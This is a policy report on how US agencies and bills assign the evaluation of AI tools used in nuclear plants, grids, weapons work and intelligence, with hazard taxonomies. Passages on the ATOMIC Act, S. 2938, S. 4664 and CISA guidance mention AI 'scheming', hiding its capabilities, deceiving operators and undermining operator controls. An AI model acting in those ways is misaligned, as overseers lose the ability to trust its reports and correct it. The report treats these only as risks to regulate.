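# Evaluating and Reducing the Risks of AI Tools in Nuclear and Critical Energy Infrastructure

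## Nuclear and energy systems, their overseers and the basic terms

AI tools now help people run nuclear power plants and electricity grids, maintain nuclear weapons and judge what foreign nuclear programmes can do. An AI tool is any system built on machine learning that a person or another system relies on, from a program that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand to a language-model agent that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Most of these tools save money or catch faults early. Some are close enough to a reactor, a high-voltage network or a state secret that an error or intrusion could do serious harm. Checking them draws on nuclear safety engineering, industrial cybersecurity and the testing of AI models, and governments are still deciding who should do it. In the United States, a 2024 Senate bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, proposed giving that department much of the work.

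### Four settings

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms to boil water and drives a turbine with the steam. After operators stop the chain reaction, the fuel keeps giving off heat, at about 6 percent of full power at first and about 1 percent a few hours later. In a large reactor, that 1 percent is about 30 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if cooling stops. Plants therefore keep backup pumps and generators that must start when needed. A typical AI tool uses vibration and temperature readings from the pumps to predict which ones need repair. If the tool misses a fault, nobody is hurt immediately, but a worn pump stays in service and could fail when it is needed.

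Grid control room operators keep generation equal to demand from second to second because the grid itself stores almost no electricity. They tell power stations to raise or lower output and keep enough capacity in reserve to cover the sudden loss of a large plant or line. The amount they hold in reserve depends on a demand forecast, and many forecasting systems now use machine learning. A forecast that is too low on a very cold evening leaves operators short of supply. According to RAND's *The use of AI for improving energy security*, companies are already deploying AI in the electricity systems of the United States, the European Union, China and the United Kingdom, while governments have made far less policy on AI in energy than on AI in general.

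The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. Since then, scientists at the weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) have assessed ageing warheads using inspections, smaller experiments and computer simulations. A detailed simulation can take a supercomputer days to run. A typical AI tool is a surrogate, a model trained on finished simulations to estimate the result of a new one in seconds. Its estimates can be badly wrong for conditions unlike any in its training data, and scientists cannot check them against new explosive tests.

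An intelligence assessment is a written judgement, with a stated degree of confidence, about another country's capabilities, such as how soon it could enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Analysts work from satellite pictures, trade records, intercepted messages and technical papers. All of this is incomplete, and an adversary may have planted some of it. A typical AI tool compares new satellite images with old ones and flags construction at a site that analysts watch. If the tool misses a building or raises a false alarm, the assessment may state the error with confidence, and a head of government may act on it. No equipment breaks down as a result, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

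### Who is responsible for what

No single American body oversees all of this, but the Department of Energy (DOE) comes closest. It owns the national laboratories, funds much of the country's energy research and is responsible for nuclear weapons through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE. NNSA maintains the warheads, works to keep others from obtaining weapons material and supports the Navy's reactors. DOE's *What is Super Intelligence?* describes a newer duty, which is to test AI models as an adversary would for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid.

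DOE also helps protect the energy sector as a whole. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one "sector risk management agency", which assesses the sector's risks and lends its owners expertise. DOE does this for energy through its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) (MeriTalk, *DOE Shuffles CESER Leadership Ranks*). CESER also sorts AI risks to the sector into categories. It issues no licenses, so it depends on owners who want its help. *DOE CESER Unveils First Strategy Plan to Strengthen Energy Sector Security* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Alex Fitzsimmons, then CESER's director, said private companies own or operate 80 percent of the sector. He said some of them have a single employee who handles all their computing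 and is also expected to defend it against foreign governments.

Most binding rules come from other bodies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent body, licenses and inspects civil reactors and can order operators to shut them down. It has no authority over nuclear weapons, and DOE sets the safety rules for most of its own nuclear sites, so a weapons laboratory and a power plant could run the same AI tool under different rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission and wholesale sale of electricity between states, and the rates that interstate gas and oil pipelines charge. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Once FERC approves a standard, American grid owners who break it face fines. State commissions regulate most of the local lines that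 bring power to houses.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps owners in every sector defend their systems, mainly by advising them. According to GAO, a presidential memorandum of April 2024 made CISA the national coordinator of the sector agencies. Homeland Security, acting through CISA, is also the lead agency for civil nuclear facilities, because the federal list counts them as a separate sector from energy. An attack on the computers of a nuclear plant that feeds the grid can therefore concern the NRC, CISA, CESER, FERC and NERC at once.

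In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects nuclear sites. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) does the same in Canada and also regulates uranium mines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, publishes safety standards that countries may adopt and sends inspectors to verify that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons. In September 2024, the NRC, CNSC and ONR jointly published a paper of principles for AI in nuclear applications.

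Recent pages from the American agencies call AI "super intelligence" or "SI". In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to use these terms wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* defines the new term as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that the order changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies, though it required a White House adviser to propose a new legal definition by late November 2026. When the NRC writes "SI", it may therefore mean a program that sorts event reports, whereas AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system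 far beyond human ability.

### The terms

Engineers distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as heat in the fuel of a shut-down reactor, or an AI tool that rates a worn pump as being in good condition. Risk combines what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. A missed fault that would be a nuisance in an office ventilation fan could be serious in a cooling pump. Risk assessments often leave out likelihood. GAO audited 17 official assessments of AI risk to infrastructure and found that none measured both likelihood and impact.

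Safety concerns accidents and errors, and security concerns deliberate acts. A pump that seizes because a bearing wore out is a safety matter, but it is a security matter if the pump seized because an intruder changed its settings. The reactor needs cooling just as much in either case. Official usage varies a little. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries co-wrote, always uses "safety" to mean physical safety and "security" to mean the protection of information and information systems.

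Operational technology (OT), the term in that title, means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It includes the controller that opens a valve but not the office email server. CISA and its partners sort OT and office systems into the levels of the Purdue Model. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the systems and screens that supervise one process at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3 and business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that staff have exported from lower levels. The pump tool would belong at level 3, and a chatbot that summarises maintenance reports at level 4. Generally, the lower the level, the fewer people there are to stop a wrong output before it affects a machine.

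That difference is one reason for the graded approach, the rule that analysis and control should be more rigorous when the possible consequences are more serious. A tool that files maintenance emails needs a quick check. A tool that advises a crew to delay repairing a cooling pump needs a thorough check, and a tool that starts and stops the pump needs an even more thorough one.

Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to an accident. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, a containment building surrounds the vessel, and backup pumps can take over if the main ones stop. The weak point of this approach is common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once, as when a flood submerges every backup generator in the same basement.

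Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates accident frequency from chains of failures and their probabilities. In an invented example, two backup pumps each fail to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Suppose one AI tool then plans the maintenance of both pumps, and a flaw in the tool leaves both unfit once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of losing both rises to roughly 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, eleven times what it was, while each pump's own chance of failure rises only from 0.01 to about 0.011. An analyst who examines the pumps one at a time could therefore miss the effect of the tool.

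A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the pump tool, the argument might be that the tool only gives advice, that technicians still open every pump at fixed intervals, and that the tool caught a known share of past faults. If the plant later drops the fixed inspections because the tool seems reliable, the use has changed and the argument no longer holds.

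Other terms come from the testing of AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A leading company's flagship model usually counts when it is released but not two years later. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. For instance, testers might feed false weather data to an isolated copy of a demand-forecasting system. Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with using only their other resources. If 10 of 100 volunteers complete a task with a search engine, and 25 of 100 similar volunteers complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that only repeats information found in any textbook may provide no uplift.

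Measuring uplift is harder where the answers are secret. Restricted Data is the US legal category for secret information on nuclear weapons, such as the dimensions of a warhead component, and on special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium. Unlike most government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the start because of its subject, a doctrine that American lawyers call "born secret". A laboratory that tests a model's answers about nuclear weapons may therefore need cleared staff and secure computers before it starts.

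### Three ways AI creates risk

In December 2023, CISA gave the sector agencies three categories of AI risk, which GAO reproduces: failures in the design and use of AI, attacks on AI systems, and attacks that use AI.

An AI tool can fail without being attacked. CISA and its partners describe model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because its input data no longer resemble its training data. Replacing a plant's pumps with a new type, for example, may cause drift. CISA and its partners also warn that false alarms can distract operators, and that operators can lose the skill to run equipment by hand because a tool has done it for years.

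An intruder who can alter an AI model, or the data it reads, can also make it report normal conditions when something is wrong, and operators' trust in the tool then helps the intruder. Older threats such as stolen passwords remain, because an AI tool is still software on a network.

An adversary can also use AI, for example to write convincing messages that trick an engineer into giving away access, or to plan a physical attack. A small utility that bans every AI tool avoids the other two problems but is still fully exposed to this one. The utility cannot test or switch off the attacker's model, so much of the defence falls to the companies that build frontier models and to government testers such as those at DOE.

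AI agents blur the division between failures and attacks. ExecutiveGov reports that CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards institute NIST have written ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents, during training or evaluation, act without instruction and undermine the controls that operators set. Classified by cause, such an incident is a failure, because no outsider is attacking the system. But the agencies adapted the practices from the procedures used to detect, contain, recover from and report cyber intrusions.

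Measures against one kind of risk can also make another worse, as the pump tool shows. Pumps seldom fail, so one plant has few failures for a model to learn from. A supplier that pools records from forty plants can train a better model, and crews will miss fewer worn pumps. But as CISA and its partners point out, an attacker who obtains centralised operating data can target equipment more precisely. The pooled records would show which plants have which weak parts. A security officer would prefer to keep each plant's data on site, cut the connection to the supplier and hold back every update until someone has examined it. Each step would make the model less accurate, because it would learn from fewer failures or drift for longer before anyone corrected it. Hardware that lets data out of the plant but nothing back in protects the plant's controls, but the pooled data remains a target and staff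 must carry updates in by hand.

The same conflict arises outside AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports on American guidance for applying "zero trust", the practice of verifying every user and device at each request, to OT. The agencies behind the guidance caution that safety and the need to keep equipment available limit what security staff can do there. Locking out an unrecognised user protects files in an office, but in a control room it might stop the operator from starting the backup pump.

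## US laws, orders and bills that assign the evaluation of AI

President Biden twice told the Department of Energy (DOE) to develop tests of AI models for nuclear danger, and President Trump withdrew both instructions. Members of Congress have proposed several times to write the task into law, so far without success. DOE still counts such testing among its responsibilities, but as of October 2026, the main orders in force set no public deadline for the work and do not require DOE to report its findings. Since 2023, the official documents have differed on who runs the tests, which models they cover and whether developers must cooperate, and they contain little about what should happen when a model does badly.

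### Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models. A testbed is an environment, such as an isolated computer network, where engineers can try out a system without putting real systems at risk. According to the order's text on GovInfo, the tools had to detect at least those outputs that could amount to nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They had to work on both existing models and those likely to appear soon. The Department of Energy also had to develop guardrails against such outputs.

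In the same order, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report their large training runs, their red-teaming results and how they protected their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would take nearly twelve days to do that many.

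The order required developers to report the results of any tests they ran, but it did not require them to run tests. At first, the reported results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. The list did not include nuclear weapons, which left the evaluation of nuclear risks largely to DOE.

The order required the agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors to assess every year how AI might make those sectors more vulnerable. The 17 assessments that GAO audited came from the first round. Independent regulators such as the NRC could contribute if they wished. The order also told the White House and the agencies to work towards making security guidelines mandatory for infrastructure owners.

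Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This removed the legal basis for the reports from developers, the yearly assessments and the instruction for DOE to build tools. The revocation did not forbid testing, so DOE could keep using the tools it had already built.

### The Department of Energy AI Act

While the order was still in force, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski tried to give DOE's part of the work a basis in law. They introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) as S. 4664 in July 2024, and Manchin's committee sent an amended version to the full Senate on 21 November. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025 without becoming law. It remains the closest thing to a design for a programme that covers all of DOE's work, from warheads to the grid, whereas later proposals concentrate on the largest models.

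Section 4(c), which contains the programme, required the Secretary of Energy to evaluate and mitigate the safety and security risks of AI systems, in consultation with the secretaries of Homeland Security, Defense and Commerce, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The list did not include the two main energy regulators, the NRC and FERC. The Secretary was free to consult them, but DOE could have classified the risks of a tool for reactor operators without hearing from the NRC, which licenses reactors.

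Section 4(c) of the bill specified only one product, a taxonomy, or organised list, of the AI risks relevant to DOE's missions. It had to include nine named risks, such as help with nuclear weapons information and deception of a human operator. With a common list, a weapons laboratory that tests a chatbot and an office that advises utilities can record their findings under the same headings, and readers can see which risks have no recorded tests.

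But the bill did not connect the list to any action. Section 4(c) did not specify which test would establish that a new model gave useful answers about nuclear weapons, how much help would be too much, or when to test again after the developer updated the model. It did not require the developer to hand the model over to DOE. The Secretary could not have used it to delay the model's release or to stop a utility from connecting an unsafe tool to its control room. For private companies, "mitigate" would have meant advice and voluntary partnerships.

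Some of this vagueness was sensible. Congress often leaves technical methods to agencies, and a test that it fixed in 2024 would have been out of date within a year or two. The lack of authority over private companies is harder to defend, because agencies can write their own test procedures but only Congress can grant them that authority.

The version of the bill that reached the Senate ordered a "comprehensive" risk programme but authorised no specific sum for it. The original bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to the text in AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies (*Department of Energy AI Act*, 2024). That money was for DOE's whole AI programme, including at least eight research centres that would each receive at least $30 million a year, and the bill reserved none of it for risk evaluation. The committee then deleted the authorisation.

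### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Biden gave more specific instructions in a memorandum of 24 October 2024, which officials call NSM-25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) divided the testing of frontier models between agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks. The memorandum assigned nuclear risk to DOE instead of the institute.

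Within DOE, the job went mainly to NNSA. The memorandum set three deadlines:

- Within 120 days, by 21 February 2025, NNSA was to "seek to develop" a way to test quickly and systematically whether models create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. This included computers for classified and unclassified tests, automated tests that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red-teamers, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model securely into a government facility.
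- Within 180 days, DOE was to use these facilities to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model no more than 30 days after receiving it. Testers would examine the model as supplied and also, where appropriate, after further training that might improve its performance.
- Within 270 days, and every year after that, DOE was to send the President a summary of its findings, a recommendation on whether anyone needed to take corrective action, and a statement on whether its testing methods were adequate.

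These duties were much firmer than anything in S. 4664. The yearly statement on methods is unusual because it would have made DOE tell the President if its own tests were poor. But the memorandum bound only the government, so a company could decline to supply its model without breaking any rule, and the 30-day period began only once NNSA had the model. The words "seek to develop" also required NNSA only to try, with no penalty if it failed. All the deadlines fell after Trump took office.

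NSM-25 remained in force for more than sixteen months after Executive Order 14110 ended. Trump ended it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), described the old memorandum as outdated and as having burdened the adoption of AI with ideological mandates. The rescission also covered the tests of whether a chatbot knows weapon secrets, although that criticism has little to do with them.

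None of NNSA's nuclear testing duties survives in the public text of NSPM-11. DOE does appear in it several times:

- The Secretary of Energy helps to plan new government computing facilities, including a "test range" for national security uses of AI.
- DOE joins other agencies in forming partnerships with willing companies to protect their AI technology from theft. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises.
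- DOE takes part in exchanges of data and models, and agencies coordinate with it on a strategy for managing AI risk in national security systems.
- DOE develops AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science and engineering with AI.

Most of these tasks concern the government's own use of AI or the protection of American companies. Writing standard test methods for national security systems was assigned to the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense), acting through NSA, and to the Director of National Intelligence. DOE could run nuclear tests as part of a joint red-team exercise, but the public text does not require it to. The annual report to the President is no longer required.

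Under NSPM-11, a classified annex was also due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The annex may well give NNSA a duty to test AI models for nuclear risks, since much of that work is already secret. If it does, outsiders cannot tell what the duty is or whether NNSA has met it, and a company deciding whether to lend its model to the government cannot look up the terms.

Congress has passed one provision that bears directly on the work, as part of the annual defence authorisation act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*). It is in force and allows NNSA to spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions. That probably covers testing a chatbot for weapons knowledge, because keeping such knowledge from spreading is one of those missions, but probably not testing whether a model could help someone attack the grid. Another department, such as Homeland Security, could still ask a weapons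 laboratory to help with a national security AI programme of this kind, but it would have to pay the full cost, and the work could not interfere with the laboratory's nuclear mission.

### Executive Order 14409

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up government tests of frontier models for hacking ability. The order, which is in force, gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides which models have crossed it, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

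The second part is a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company can ask the government whether a model in development is above the threshold. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. A company that offers only three days of access still meets the terms. Under the order, this section cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

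The order does not mention nuclear risk and gives the Secretary of Energy no role. Other agencies may join "as appropriate", which leaves room for DOE. But the threshold depends only on cyber capability. A model that could provide dangerous information about nuclear materials but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below it, and the order would give nobody a reason to examine that model.

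The order is more useful for the electricity grid. Homeland Security must make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities, to obtain cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, the covered models. The Treasury, NSA and CISA must also set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and helps distribute patches. A utility with one computer specialist might get early warning of a flaw in its control software, and perhaps a covered model to help look for others.

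### Two bills that would require testing

Two bills in the current Congress would make cooperation with DOE mandatory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or S. 2938, in September 2025. Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), known as the ATOMIC Act or H.R. 9965, on 27 July 2026. Neither is law. In August 2026, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), showed no action on the ATOMIC Act since its introduction.

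The details of the ATOMIC Act below come from its sponsors' release, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and an article in the Utah newspaper Deseret News (2026).

| | S. 2938 | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, deception by AI, and harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets | Risks involving nuclear weapons, materials, facilities and information |
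| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | At least $2 billion invested in AI over five years; Deseret News adds very large training compute as an alternative |
| Compulsion | Developers must join the programme and supply code, training data and weights on request; no deployment otherwise | Developers must provide secure access and technical information |
| Penalty | At least $1 million for each day of violation | None in either account |
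| First report to Congress | 360 days after enactment | Within one year |
| Duration | Seven years | Seven years |

S. 2938 is far stricter. It would ban a developer from releasing a model unless the developer had joined the programme and supplied what DOE asked for. The bill sets no other conditions, such as a pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. DOE would give the developer a formal report of the risks and recommend ways to contain them. It would also send Congress proposals for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. Although DOE could punish a company for refusing a test, it could not punish one for ignoring the results until Congress acted on those proposals.

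The minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. A company that has just reached the ATOMIC Act's $2 billion threshold has invested an average of $400 million a year, so this fine would nearly double its costs. The largest developers invest many times as much and might accept the minimum fine to keep a model on sale, although the bill sets no maximum.

The ATOMIC Act covers less ground. Its central term is "AI nuclear incident", which according to Deseret News has five kinds:

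- a model generates information or assistance that is likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- a model generates Restricted Data;
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains unauthorised access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it;
- an AI system engages in "scheming" in connection with weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles. S. 2938 defines scheming as behaviour that deceives the people who design or operate a system, for example by hiding what it can do.

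The item on Restricted Data could apply to a model that has never had access to a secret document. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, so a model that derived a weapon detail from published physics would still have generated Restricted Data.

Jacobs introduced the bill with the words "No one wants another Three-Mile Island". The 1979 accident at that Pennsylvania power plant began with equipment failures, and the operators made it worse because they misread what was happening in the reactor. It did not involve an attack or a leaked secret. If an AI tool misled a control room crew in a similar way, the error would not clearly be an incident under the bill unless the crew lost control of the facility. An AI tool that told a crew to leave a worn cooling pump in service would also fall outside the definition. The bill does not cover a blackout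 caused by a faulty demand forecast, because that does not involve nuclear systems.

Deseret News gives the ATOMIC Act's compute threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second", almost certainly a slip for a total of 10²⁶ operations, the measure in S. 2938, since no existing computer is close to that speed. Both triggers are rough guides to danger. Training compute is easy to check and roughly tracks ability, but a compute threshold misses a small model trained on specialised nuclear documents. Under S. 2938, the Secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution.

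A threshold based on spending does not cover cheap models. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing the largest developers would in effect test the smaller ones, because many small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, train their models on the answers of large models. His argument is stronger for knowledge than for safeguards. If a large model can explain a dangerous process, a model trained on its answers might too. But the smaller developer can leave out the training that makes the large model refuse, and a test of the large model would not detect this.

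DOE already places its nuclear facilities in hazard categories according to whether an accident could cause harm beyond the site boundary, across the site, or only around the work itself. Facilities in the higher categories need more analysis. A similar scale for AI would start from what a model could do, or what it is connected to, and would apply the graded approach instead of the single cutoff in the two bills. It would also be harder to administer, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it, whereas an engineer can work out a facility's category from the amount of radioactive material inside.

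Other members of Congress seek only disclosure. The Office of Rep. Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft from June, concerns the reporting of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to speed up cyberattacks on industrial systems and critical infrastructure. A reporting rule costs the government less than a testing programme, but it depends on developers looking for these capabilities.

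### Should the promoter also be the judge?

S. 4664, S. 2938 and the ATOMIC Act all put the evaluation of AI in a department that also promotes AI. An official whose department's reputation depends on AI may be slow to publish a finding that AI is unsafe. S. 4664 made risk evaluation one component of a programme whose stated purpose was to promote the use of AI in DOE's missions. The conflict of interest has grown since then. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that Maloy introduced the ATOMIC Act a week after the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission.

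The Atomic Energy Commission is a well-known American example of this problem. From 1954, it both encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and licensed the plants they built. By the early 1970s, critics, including some scientists in its own laboratories, accused it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the licensing of civil reactors to the new NRC. The half of the commission that promoted nuclear technology, including research and weapons, went to an agency that became part of DOE in 1977.

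Congress is still debating the issue for reactors. In July 2026 a House subcommittee approved six nuclear bills, one of which would require DOE to publish its decisions to authorise reactors. *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026), by Daily Energy Insider, reports that Democrats tied their support for the package to the NRC's independence.

NSA has a similar conflict of interest under Executive Order 14409. It defends American government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws is valuable for both. NSA might want to keep others from getting such a model, or from learning about the flaws it finds, for longer than the public interest requires. It might also be reluctant to explain a decision when doing so would reveal what it considers an advanced attack. Because the benchmarks are classified,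 a developer would find it hard to contest NSA's decision.

Defenders of these arrangements reply that nobody else can do the work. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a warhead is correct, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is Restricted Data. An independent institute without cleared staff could count a model's refusals, but it could not tell a real secret from a confident wrong answer. Much the same is true of NSA and the most advanced methods of attack. This reply is convincing for weapons knowledge. DOE's conflict of interest is also milder there than the Atomic Energy Commission's was, because DOE has little to gain from passing a commercial chatbot that leaks DOE's secrets.

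The reply is much weaker for the AI tools that plants and utilities use. Judging a demand forecaster or a pump-monitoring tool takes engineering data and operating records, which may be commercially sensitive but are rarely classified. The NRC and NERC already handle such material. DOE's special knowledge therefore matters less for these tools, and its conflict of interest is greater because these are the tools it most wants to see in use.

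Outsiders can check DOE's work even when it involves secret weapons knowledge. S. 2938 would have DOE arrange classified assessments by independent third parties "to the extent feasible". Oversight of DOE's weapons sites offers a tested model. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety at these sites, which had stayed outside the NRC's authority after 1974. The board's staff have clearances and can inspect the sites. The board can't fine DOE or close a building, but the Secretary of Energy must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. A similar board for AI could read the classified test results and tell the public whether DOE had acted on them, while the weapons laboratories kept running the tests.

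## Finding and classifying the hazards of an AI tool

Whichever agency judges AI tools must first work out what could go wrong with each one. Its staff list the tools in use, describe what each can affect, identify how it could cause harm, and classify the hazards so that others can compare them. American agencies have done the listing better than the other steps. GAO audited the 17 sector assessments and found that all of them identified uses of AI, but none fully carried out six basic activities of risk assessment. Besides listing uses, those activities include documenting a method, identifying potential risks, evaluating the level of risk and identifying ways to reduce it, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*.

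### Listing the tools and what they can affect

Even the lists leave out much of what an analyst needs. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed the federal assessments for a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*. DOE's summary discussed AI that directs or assists the control of energy infrastructure, but did not specify whether this meant generative AI, such as a language model, or older machine learning that forecasts and finds patterns. The difference matters because a forecasting model can produce a wrong number, while a language model can also generate a convincing but false explanation for it. The researchers often could not tell whether companies were already using a tool, planning to use it or only discussing the idea. Federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI,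 but these do not cover the industries they oversee.

Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that Arizona's utility regulator, the Arizona Corporation Commission, asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. As of August 2026, no other state had opened a formal examination of this kind. A utility may not know all the ways it uses AI, because suppliers add AI features to software it already owns. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that FERC raised the issue of AI tools' access in its 2026 cybersecurity audits under CIP-004-7, a NERC standard on who may access sensitive grid systems.

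An inventory can also turn up tools that nobody needs, and the simplest way to eliminate their hazards is to remove them. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory and the consultancy ScottMadden, cites data in which 95 percent of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. The data come from many industries and are not specific to the grid.

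The next task is to describe what each tool can affect. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sorted more than 150 uses of AI in infrastructure into ten categories. Crichton and colleagues use three broad ones: office computing, operational technology, and uses specific to a sector, such as forecasting electricity demand. Categories like these help with counting, but they reveal little about danger. A forecaster that helps planners write next year's budget and a forecaster that sets tomorrow's generator schedule fall into the same category. A planner has months to correct an error in the budget, whereas a control room may have only a few hours to correct the schedule. For hazard analysis, an inventory entry would need to record at least:

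- what data the tool reads, and who can change those data
- what the tool can change, either directly or through a person who acts on its output
- how long that person has to notice an error
- who can update the tool, and how its users would find out
- what the staff would do if the tool stopped working.

### The nine risks in S. 4664

The Department of Energy AI Act would have required DOE to classify the risks relevant to its missions. The U.S. Congress text of the bill, as the committee sent it to the Senate, describes the risks as "abilities" of AI. There are nine:

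1. generating information at a given classification level
2. helping to generate nuclear weapons information
3. helping to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to nonproliferation, infrastructure, the economy, security or energy
4. helping to create malware and other means of cyberattack that seriously endanger national security
5. undermining public trust in AI or in national security
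6. deceiving a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise working against their goals
7. acting with little or no human involvement in ways that conflict with human intentions
8. being vulnerable to "data compromise by malicious cyber actors"
9. being vulnerable to any other emerging or unforeseen risk that the Secretary of Energy identifies.

The original bill had only the first seven items. The committee added the last two and extended the taxonomy to datasets, a sensible change for a department that holds so much secret data. It also narrowed item 3 from "threats or hazards" to threats alone, which fits deliberate harm better than accidents.

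Most of the list describes what a model can do, and testers can check much of that by questioning the model on its own. This suits a weapons laboratory that wants to know whether a chatbot can reproduce its secrets. But the items overlap. A correct answer about a warhead could count under item 1 because it is secret, item 2 because of its subject and item 3 because of the harm it could do, so an office that counted findings under each item might report one bad answer as three. Item 5, loss of public trust, is usually a consequence of some other failure.

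The list omits ordinary error, which is a large gap for a programme meant to cover power plants and grids. If a maintenance tool rates a worn cooling pump as being in good condition, it has not deceived anyone in the usual sense, acted on its own or been compromised by an attacker. DOE could record the case only under item 9, along with every other hazard that the list does not name.

### CESER's four categories

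CESER, DOE's office for energy security, worked with energy companies and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on an interim assessment and published a summary in April 2024. The summary identifies ten broad kinds of AI application in energy infrastructure and four categories of risk (DOE, 2024). Three of the risk categories (unintended failure, attack on the AI and hostile use of AI) closely match those that CISA gave all the sector agencies. The fourth is a compromised supply chain, for example when a software library that the supplier built into a tool contains malicious code.

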